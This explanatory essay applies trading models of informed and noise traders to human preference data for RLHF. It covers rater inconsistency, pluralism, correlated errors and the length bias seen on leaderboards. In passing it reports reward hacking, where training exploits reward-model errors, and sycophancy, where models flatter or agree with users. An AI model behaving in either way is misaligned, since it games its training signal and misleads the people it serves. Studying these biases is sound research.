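# Modeling human preference data as a mix of informed and noise signals

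## Preference data and the trading models behind the idea

Preference data are records of people's choices between outputs of an AI system. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect many of these choices and train their models on them so that the models produce more of what people preferred. The people who choose are called raters, though papers also call them annotators, workers, labelers or experts.

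Raters differ in what they know. One can see that a drug dose is wrong, another goes by the tone of the answer, and a third clicks at random to finish the shift. Economists have long studied a similar mixture in financial markets, where some traders know something about what a share is worth and others trade for unrelated reasons. The same idea can be applied to preference data by treating each judgment as coming either from an informed rater, whose choices track the quality being measured, or from a noise rater, whose choices are random or follow a cue unrelated to that quality. The informed share is the fraction of judgments that come from informed raters.

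The idea is attractive because, in the classic trading models, a dealer can learn a share's value from orders even when most of them carry no information. But raters may make the same errors. If most of them like longer answers, their errors no longer cancel, and it is unclear how much of the experts' signal a training procedure can still recover.

### From a comparison to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, who had succeeded Zuma in 2018, and suggested checking recent sources because political positions change. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also many times longer and more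 courteous. A rater who knew nothing of South African politics and simply liked fuller answers would have given the same label.

Raters often report how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. The most common technique, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A five-point scale allows a tie, while an eight-point scale forces a choice. Developers then tend to discard the strength of the preference. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, for example, researchers collected ratings on an eight-point scale and reduced them to binary labels before training. Lambert also notes that the chosen answer may be incorrect, since the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative shown. Outsiders can check little of this because, as of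 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

To get from choices to numbers, developers suppose that every answer has an unobserved quality score, its reward, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores, the reward gap. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

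$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the better answer is chosen.

A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to give each answer a score. In practice developers take a language model, remove its final output layer and attach one that emits a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible, which means maximizing

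$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the question, $y_{w,i}$ the answer the rater preferred and $y_{l,i}$ the other one. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can therefore fix relative rewards and never absolute ones.

The formula also omits who made each choice, which rater-specific models try to account for. Suppose a thousand people compare the same two answers and 650 prefer A. If the scores are free to fit this pair, the best-fitting difference between them is log(650/350), about 0.62, whatever led those 650 people to choose A.

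Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. Developers first fine-tune the language model on demonstration answers written by people, then fit the reward model, and finally use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers with higher scores. Because unrestricted training on the score can end up exploiting the reward model's errors, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits the damage. The approach was used to train other kinds of agents before it was applied to chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compared short segments of an agent's behavior, and those comparisons replaced the reward that the environment would normally supply.

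*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the best policy under the drift penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant for each question, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. DPO can therefore calculate the difference in reward between two answers from the probabilities given by the starting model and the model being trained, put it into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on that. A systematic error in the choices reaches the finished model whether it is trained with DPO or with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

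### Traders who know and traders who do not

The language of noise comes mainly from the economist Fischer Black. Black (1986), in *Noise*, describes noise trading as trading on noise as if it were information. Some people do it because they like to trade, and others because they cannot tell noise from information. Black and Stone (1982), in *Futures Markets and Public Policy*, had already contrasted "noise traders" with "information traders".

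Black argued that markets need noise traders. Without them, someone who wants to trade on real knowledge of a company realizes that only another informed person would take the other side, and that one of the two must be making a mistake. If the mistaken one declines, no trade happens. Noise traders are willing to take the other side, and their losses pay for informed traders' research, but their trading also adds noise to prices. Black expected informed traders to trade more aggressively the further a price strayed from the true value, and guessed that prices stay between half and twice that value at least 90% of the time.

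Black was pessimistic about telling informed traders from noise traders. Returns are so erratic that a good record is little evidence that a trader is informed. Traders cannot be sure themselves, since someone who trades on a fact the price already reflects is in effect trading on noise. Raters can misjudge themselves in the same way. A conscientious rater who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy is a noise rater on that comparison, but will sincerely report having judged on the merits.

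### Learning a value from anonymous orders

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985), published a year before Black's essay, describes how a dealer should learn from a mix of informed and uninformed customers. The dealer quotes an ask price, at which anyone may buy one share, and a bid price, at which anyone may sell one. Customers arrive anonymously, one at a time. Some know what the share is worth, and the rest trade for other reasons, such as losing a job or saving for old age. The dealer loses money to informed customers and has to win it back from the others, so the ask is higher than the bid even if the dealer has no costs and makes no profit. Each quote already accounts for what the next order would reveal. The ask, for example, is the expected value of the share given that the next customer buys.

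Glosten and Milgrom give the example of a stock worth either 11 or 1. Suppose the two values are equally likely at the start, and the fraction of customers who are informed, which they write as α, is 0.3. In the simplest version, uninformed customers buy or sell with equal probability whatever the price. If the value is high, every informed customer buys and so does half of the rest, so the chance of a buy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the value is low, only uninformed customers buy, and the chance is 0.35. By Bayes' theorem, a buy multiplies the odds of the high value by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. In general, the multiplier is (1 + α)/(1 − α).

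| Orders so far | Odds on the high value | Probability of the high value | Expected value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.500 | 6.00 |
| One buy | 1.86 | 0.650 | 7.50 |
| Two buys | 3.45 | 0.775 | 8.75 |
| Three buys | 6.41 | 0.865 | 9.65 |

The dealer's first ask is thus 7.50, and by the same reasoning the first bid is 4.50. A sell divides the odds by 1.86, so it cancels a buy, and the odds depend only on the number of buys minus the number of sells.

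With an informed share of 0.3, the dealer needs an excess of eight orders in the right direction to reach odds of 99 to 1 on the true value. That excess grows by 0.3 per order on average, so this takes about 27 orders. With an informed share of 0.1, each order is weaker evidence and the excess also builds more slowly, so the dealer needs about 230 orders. The dealer still learns the true value when the informed share α is small, but Glosten and Milgrom show that the time required grows roughly as 1/α².

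This result depends on Glosten and Milgrom's assumption that uninformed customers trade for reasons that are independent of the share's value and of one another's reasons. They also assume that the dealer knows the probabilities that govern who arrives, which in the example means knowing that α is 0.3.

The same arithmetic describes a comparison between two answers, with "prefers answer A" in place of "buys." If 30% of raters recognize the better answer and the others flip coins, 65% of the choices go to the better one, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 0.62, the logarithm of the dealer's 1.86. The reward model therefore gets the direction right, but the size of the gap reflects how many raters recognized the better answer. A slightly better answer would get the same 0.62 as a vastly better one if 30% of raters recognized each.

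When Glosten and Milgrom let uninformed traders respond to prices, those traders leave if the spread is too wide. With 30% of traders informed, there may be no ask price at which the dealer breaks even, and buying then stops. Preference collection can't stop this way for lack of noise raters, because nobody quotes raters a price.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, lets traders decide how much to trade. A single insider knows the value $v$. Noise traders submit a random net quantity $u$ that has nothing to do with $v$. Market makers see only the sum of the two orders, and they set the price equal to the expected value given that sum. With $p_0$ for the value expected beforehand, $\sigma_v$ for the standard deviation of the value and $\sigma_u$ for that of the noise orders, the solution is

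$$x = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v}(v - p_0), \qquad p = p_0 + \lambda (x + u), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}$$

in the notation of Nakamura (2026), in *The Privacy Subsidy in Market Microstructure*, where $x$ is the insider's order. Suppose that the expected value is 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and that noise orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. An insider who knows that the share is worth 110 buys 1,000. If the noise orders happen to net out to zero, the price rises to 105, halfway to the truth. If noise traders happen to sell 1,000, the price stays at 100 and the insider's order is invisible. But the noise averages zero, and in Kyle's limiting case of continuous trading the price has absorbed everything the insider knows by the close.

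Doubling the noise in Kyle's model leaves the price just as informative, because the insider responds by trading twice as much, which the extra noise conceals. I don't expect this to carry over to preference data.

An informed rater gives one judgment per comparison and has no reason to give more because others are guessing, so extra noise raters dilute the signal. The closest equivalent to order size is the grade on the rating scale, which developers mostly discard. Glosten and Milgrom's model, in which each order is for a single share, therefore fits preference data better than a model in which traders choose their order size.

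Later economists relaxed the assumption that noise is independent of everything else. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) allows essentially arbitrary correlations among the variables of Kyle's one-auction model. *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders* (Noh, 2026) adds traders who trade with or against price movements. If they react weakly, the outcome stays close to Kyle's, but strong reactions can amplify price swings and may allow several equilibria.

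### When the noise shares a mood

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) presents a model in which irrational traders, called noise traders, affect prices because they are all wrong in the same way at the same time. Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama had argued that such traders hardly matter for prices, because rational traders trade against them, take their money and eventually drive them out.

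Two assets pay the same fixed dividend $r$ forever. One always trades at a price of 1. The other exists in limited quantity, and since it pays exactly the same it ought to cost 1 as well. A fraction μ of investors are noise traders, who in each period misjudge the second asset's next price by a common amount $\rho_t$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\rho^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\rho$. The other investors forecast correctly. Everyone dislikes risk, to a degree γ, and everyone has to sell after one period. The price is then

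$$p_t = 1 + \frac{\mu(\rho_t - \rho^*)}{1+r} + \frac{\mu\rho^*}{r} - \frac{2\gamma\mu^2\sigma_\rho^2}{r(1+r)^2}$$

The second term is the effect of today's mood compared with the usual one, and the third is the effect of the usual mood. The last is a discount that investors demand because the mood may change before they sell. With 70% noise traders, no average bias, a standard deviation of 0.1 in mood, a dividend of 0.05 and γ = 0.5, the price averages 0.91. It rises to 0.98 when the mood is one standard deviation above normal and falls to 0.84 when it is one below, although the dividend never changes.

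The informed investors in this model know exactly how wrong the noise traders are today but can't predict how their beliefs will change. An investor who buys at 0.84 may have to sell when the noise traders are even more pessimistic, and so buys too little to bring the price up to 1. With longer horizons, this risk shrinks and prices move closer to 1.

De Long and colleagues require noise traders' errors to be "marketwide rather than idiosyncratic". If noise traders made unrelated mistakes about many small assets, informed investors could spread their bets and remove the mispricing. A preference for long answers is marketwide in this sense because it affects questions about medicine and cooking alike. Collecting comparisons on more topics therefore does not average it out.

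Noise traders who are moderately optimistic on average can earn more than informed traders, because they hold more of the asset that their own trading makes risky. Profit therefore does not reliably identify them. De Long and colleagues also model newcomers who copy whichever strategy has recently earned more. In the version where dividends are certain, noise traders tend to take over the market if their share is above a certain level. A rater scored by agreement with the crowd similarly benefits from sharing the crowd's tastes.

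A shared mood does even more harm to Glosten and Milgrom's dealer if the dealer doesn't know about it. Suppose the share is worth 1, so the informed 30% sell, while the other 70% all buy out of shared enthusiasm. The dealer still assumes that this 70% are equally likely to buy or sell. After ten typical orders, seven buys and three sells, the dealer is 92% confident that the share is worth 11. After a hundred such orders, the dealer's odds on that wrong value exceed 50 billion to one. A dealer who knew of the enthusiasm could learn the true value from a single sell, because only informed customers would be selling.

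A reward model is in the uninformed dealer's position. Suppose the same population compares a short correct answer with a long wrong one, and 70% of raters choose by length. The correct answer wins 30% of the comparisons, the fitted gap is log(0.3/0.7), about −0.85, and further training pushes the language model toward the wrong answer. Adding raters of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Preference data also lack the partial check that De Long and colleagues' informed investors provide, because a rater who notices that the others overrate length cannot bet against them. Whoever fits the model has to make any correction, and how hard that is depends on the bias. Lambert's textbook lists wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that are easier to detect and reduce in training. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, is harder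 because it reflects tendencies in the raters that developers often do not think to cover in their instructions.

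## Deciding what a rater can be informed about

In Glosten and Milgrom's market model, a share has a value that doesn't depend on anyone's orders, and informed traders know it before other people do. When raters compare two answers, there may be no such value to know, so a modeler who wants to divide them into informed and noise raters first has to decide what, if anything, they could be right about.

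It is sometimes easy to decide what a rater can be informed about. A proof is either valid or has a gap, so a rater who prefers a flawed proof to a valid one has made a mistake, even if many other raters made it too. The same is true of a medical answer that recommends a dose. Nobody needs to know the right dose at the time of the rating, as long as it doesn't depend on what the raters think and somebody could check it.

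Readers can disagree about writing style without either being misinformed, as when one likes a dry summary and another likes a chatty one. Contested moral questions are harder to classify, because philosophers disagree about whether they have true answers. Even philosophers who think they do have no agreed way to find them, so a modeler has no agreed answers to score raters against.

Some questions look factual but have more than one right answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A modeler who treats 1957 as the truth will count a rater from Sabah who prefers 1963 as uninformed. A more precise question would solve the problem in this case.

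### Three jobs a rater might be doing

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension role, they stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. In the evidence role, they tell the designers about something that doesn't depend on the designers' wishes, which may be a fact or a community's opinion. In the authority role, they represent the public, and their choice counts because of who they are.

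The trading models fit the case where ratings are evidence about facts. A value exists, some raters know more about it than others, and designers have reason to listen to a rater who disagrees with them. Coyne recommends choosing such raters for their expertise.

When raters are asked about opinion, the wording of the question determines whether they can be informed. Suppose 30% of a community find a word offensive. If raters are asked whether they find it offensive themselves, the 30% who say yes are not mistaken, and a designer who removes them as outliers pushes the estimate of offensiveness toward zero. If they are asked whether most people would find it offensive, the question has one right answer, and some raters know their community better than others do. For raters' own opinions, Coyne advises designers not to check raters against one another or against an answer key, and to keep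 the percentages instead of a majority verdict.

Extension also has a right answer, which the designers supply. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, its researchers wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences". They compared candidate raters' labels with their own and set a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. An informed rater here is one who predicts the researchers' preferences well. If the researchers liked long answers, a rater who shared that taste would be informed, and one who judged only by accuracy would look noisy. Coyne therefore considers extension and evidence incompatible in most cases. The exception is when designers themselves want to track some outside standard, in which case they should choose raters for their knowledge of it.

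The split between informed and noise raters doesn't fit questions that a representative group has the authority to settle by choosing, because there is no earlier answer for its members to know. Scoring members and dropping the low scorers would also make the group less representative, which undermines its claim to decide. Coyne thinks authority and evidence can sometimes combine, as in a jury, whose verdict carries weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are selected by chance. But if a court dismissed jurors for past dissent, its verdicts would lose the weight that comes from random selection.

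| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | What an informed rater would know |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | The correct dose |
| Is it offensive to repeat a slur from a popular song? | Evidence about opinion | What the community thinks |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence | What the designers want |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | Authority | Nothing, since the raters' choice settles it |

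The last row shows that the existence of a fact isn't always enough. Somebody won the election, but raters have to judge whether a chatbot should take a stance on it, which Coyne regards as a matter of democratic legitimacy.

Most preference data aren't sorted like this. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't say whose understanding of those words to apply. In an early project, Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne suspects that vague instructions explain some of the low agreement among raters, and recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities. That doesn't help with existing data, where a single label doesn't show which quality the rater cared about, as with the two answers about South Africa's president.

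### Whether raters hold the preferences they report

All three roles assume that raters have a judgment to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that often they may not. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's finding in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers that were close to random. They divide raters' responses into four types:

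- A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no view and answers because the task demands it.
- A constructed preference is a view that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can change it.
- A measurement artifact reflects a failure of the task, such as a rater misunderstanding the scale.
- A genuine preference reflects what the rater actually values, though the rater may not have fully worked it out.

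They also propose four tests of consistency. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the two answers, or compare a rater's positions on different items that involve the same value. Low consistency over time points to non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording points to constructed preferences. Sensitivity to order suggests the rater is taking shortcuts. Conflicting positions across items may mean the rater has no coherent view.

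Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). In each dataset, Ghafouri's team found pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted, since a much larger pool in their appendix gives about 55%.

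In 44 of the PRISM cases, a rater gave different scores to the same answer from the same model. One rater scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Four were artifacts, and one was a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because every case was inconsistent to begin with. The classification also relied on the researchers' sense of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

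PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers used it to test the effect of wording instead. On three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent, 17% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

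The averages for two of these pairs are more informative than the extreme cases. Differences of more than 30 points were about as common on the reactor pair (24%) as on a pair about reverse-engineering software (22%). But the average score differed by 15 points between the two reactor prompts and by only 1 point between the two software prompts. The raters' differences canceled out on the software pair but tended to go in the same direction on the reactor pair, so adding more raters would not have removed the difference there. The raters may also have noticed a real difference between the reactor prompts, since a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

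The paper's main result is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points. Its appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

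To count flipped labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, draws from only the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and draws from only the inconsistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two, but the 11% from removing the inconsistent raters is still a substantial change to a safety dataset. Because the inconsistent raters were also more lenient on average, their influence doesn't cancel out as random errors would. The study did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

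### Why consistency does not show that a rater is informed

The harm results depend on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. They divided the variance of a rater's scores within one theme, such as child harm, by the variance they would expect in a random selection of that rater's scores. They count a ratio near 0 as a stable preference and a ratio near 1 as a weak or absent one. But Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so a single theme can contain both mild and severe requests.

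Suppose there are two themes, children and money, each with equal numbers of mild and severe prompts. One rater gives every mild prompt 20 and every severe prompt 80. These scores vary as much within each theme as they do overall, so the ratio is about 1. Another rater ignores severity and gives every prompt about children 80 and every prompt about money 20, so the ratio is 0. The filter would keep the second rater and drop the first, even though only the first scored prompts by how harmful they were.

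Tests that repeat the same item avoid this problem, but a rater who always picks the longer answer passes them. That rater makes the same choice a week later, when the item is reworded, and when the answers are swapped, and applies the same rule to every topic. An informed rater may do worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater facing a reward gap of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, so gives the same verdict twice only 61% of the time. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, an informed rater's repeated verdicts look almost random.

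Ghafouri and colleagues recognize part of this. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply that reading consistently for years. They note that consistency tests can't detect such differences and recommend other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. Consistency tests are good at catching people who click at random, but they can't catch someone who steadily prefers the wrong thing.

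Inconsistency can also come from the task. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 of Anthropic's comparisons in two formats, choosing between the two answers in one and scoring each answer separately in the other. The same person's verdicts matched across formats 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different people made the same direct choice (59%). Most items that sharply divided raters in one format did not do so in the other. A modeler with data from only one format could easily attribute inconsistency to the raters when the format caused it.

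### The pluralist objection

Pluralists object to the word "noise" because training ignores whatever judgments a modeler treats as noise, so the modeler has in effect decided whose preferences count. Coyne discusses the risk for minorities, whose views can disappear when designers remove outliers or average out disagreement. Majorities can be overridden too. If 70% of raters choose longer answers, a modeler may call this a bias, but perhaps those raters like thorough explanations. In that case, giving more weight to a few experts who prefer brevity would impose the experts' taste on most users.

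Li and colleagues treat disagreement in PluriHarms as a signal of differing perspectives. They found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. Traits like these explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. They point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits what traits could explain. Their results show that some of the disagreement is systematic, but a shared error would be systematic too. The correlation with experience of toxicity could arise because people who have suffered online abuse know more about the harm it does, or because they have become quicker to see harm where there is little.

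Chua and colleagues tried to show that several answers can be acceptable at once. They asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses to locally relevant prompts as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and three raters. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more raters, so keeping only the most popular response would discard another that most raters accepted.

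That number is weaker evidence than it seems. The raters accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority approval. The raters' written reasons are better evidence, because they show that some of the discarded responses made sense from a local, practical or cultural point of view.

Some developers already try to separate error from disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors and models the remaining variation as legitimate. In its example, two raters agree that one answer is better but disagree about whether the other is normal or bad. Pluralists are more concerned about raters who prefer opposite answers for good reasons, and an example about degrees of quality doesn't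 settle how to treat their labels.

The objection is right about taste and about disputes that no standard can settle. There is nothing to be informed about in those cases, so calling anyone a noise rater is a mistake. The objection has much less force for facts, because a majority's preference for the wrong dose doesn't make that dose safe. For everything in between, a modeler can reduce the risk of mislabeling raters by always naming the quality being judged. The same person can be a noise rater on medical accuracy and a good source on which explanations patients enjoy reading. But someone still has to decide how much accuracy and enjoyment should each count, because scoring the raters doesn't determine those weights.

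### What one reward can represent when raters differ

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study the case where the modeler accepts that raters have different values but still needs to train one model for everybody. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for their type. The pooled choices then generally don't follow the Bradley–Terry model for any single reward function.

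*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) had already illustrated a problem that can arise when raters' choices are pooled without recording who made them. In its example, one simulated rater likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. Each rater is consistent, but their pooled choices look contradictory, and a model trained on them learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither rater likes.

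For a single target, Shirali and colleagues favor the average of the types' rewards, weighted by the number of people in each type. Comparisons reveal each type's rewards only up to an added constant. They show that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine the rewards so that the ranking of answers doesn't depend on those constants. Equal weight per person is then the natural choice, though they acknowledge that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

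With unlimited data, standard training ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives in the dataset, a version of a voting rule called the Borda count, rather than by this average. In one of the paper's examples, 90% of people prefer answer B to answer A by 0.5, and the other 10% find B offensive and prefer A by 10.5. The average favors A by 0.6, but B wins 56% of the comparisons because each choice counts once, however strongly the person feels. A reward model trained on this pair will favor B by log(56/44), or 0.24.

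Very different populations can produce the same 56%:

| Population | Choices for B | Same rater gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slightly prefers B, by a gap of 0.24 | 56% | 51% |
| 12% know that B is better and 88% flip coins | 56% | 56% |
| 90% mildly prefer B and 10% find it offensive | 56% | 58% |

A modeler who assumes a mix of informed and noise raters will mistake the third population for the second and conclude that a small group of experts has identified B as the better answer. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, without information about who gave which label, no method can reliably learn which answer has the higher average reward.

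Shirali and colleagues show that linking just two judgments by the same person is enough to estimate how much people differ, and they use the estimate to bring training closer to the average reward. In the table, linked judgments separate the first population from the other two fairly easily. The second and third are harder to tell apart, because repeated answers show that raters differ but not whether they differ in knowledge or in values.

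The modeler has to draw that distinction using information other than the choices. If the comparisons concern a fact, the modeler can sensibly ask which raters track it and how closely. If they concern the designers' wishes, the modeler can ask the same thing, using the designers' verdicts as the standard. If they concern opinion, the modeler can estimate how a population divides, provided the raters represent it. The modeler can't learn from any amount of preference data which side of a moral dispute is correct or whose taste should prevail.

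## Measuring errors that many raters share

Even when a comparison has a right answer, the vote count alone doesn't show whether raters' errors are random or shared. Many statistical methods assume that the errors are independent. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), this assumption holds only if errors come from pure mistakes or inattention and don't depend on what the text contains. A preference for long answers violates it. To detect such a preference, a modeler needs more than the votes, such as known answers, better-informed raters, or pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

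### Whether errors fall on the same items

The most direct test uses items with known answers. The modeler marks each rater right or wrong on each item and calculates how strongly the raters' mistakes correlate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this test to nine AI models that labeled 1,000 items. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

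$$\frac{9}{1 + (9-1)\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Errors can also correlate because some items are hard for everyone. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) therefore divides a rater's error into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies and noise that varies between sessions. But when an item is so hard that raters can only guess between two answers, nine raters will all guess wrong only once in 512 times on average. If almost everyone gets a large number of comparisons wrong, something probably misled the raters, and the modeler can look for what the wrongly preferred answers have in common. Among the nine AI models, 51% of the unanimous mistakes were reports of a contradiction where there was none.

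Raters may agree because their labels are correct or because they share a bias (*JABER*, 2026), so their agreement is no substitute for known answers.

Raters may also use chatbots to help them judge. If many of them consult the same few models, those models' correlated errors could end up in labels that look like independent human judgments. *Nine Judges* gives a reason to worry about this, but it tested models rather than people, so it doesn't estimate the effect. A developer could measure it by letting a random half of the raters use AI tools and comparing error correlations between the two halves.

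### Comparing crowd workers with experts

When there is no answer key, researchers can compare crowd workers with experts on the same items. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) does this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd workers and two screened experts rated each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed about half the time, so the main analysis covers only the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, another dataset, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

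Random error alone could produce these figures, so they don't by themselves show that experts know something the crowd doesn't. Suppose all four raters come from the same population and each independently picks the better answer 82% of the time. When the raters within each pair agree, the two pairs will still pick opposite answers about 9% of the time.

Jha also found that all three AI judges tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha does not establish the cause. The judges may share the crowd's tastes, or the experts' labels may be noisier.

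Switching from expert to crowd labels didn't change the ranking of MultiPref's six models. This is weak reassurance, since Jha estimates that the same shifts in win rates would reorder a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. Training a reward model on crowd labels is even riskier, because it uses the labels individually.

Outside preference data, comparisons with experts show similar gaps. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowd workers and AI models with the original human coders of texts from 14 papers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the crowd workers averaged 0.20 and the AI models 0.33. These disagreements could again be random.

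Finding a shared bias requires looking at the direction of the crowd's errors. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examines conversations in which experts found a reply dismissive. In 48% of them, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts split this way. This suggests that crowd workers give replies too much credit for empathy, though the figure alone doesn't rule out equally common errors in the other direction. For preference data, the equivalent check is whether the replies the crowd prefers are longer, more confident or more flattering than the ones experts prefer.

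### Length and formatting

Much of the evidence on length comes from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry regression to the votes. *Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, which then ran the site, added terms to this regression for differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. These terms estimate how much each feature sways votes, given which two models are competing.

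Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. The next largest was 0.031, for lists. If LMSYS scaled the features by their standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's wins 56% of the time. Adjusting for all four features lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

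Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives newer figures from a similar leaderboard. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than its rival, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Those raw rates also reflect any other differences between long and short answers. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects they saw the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

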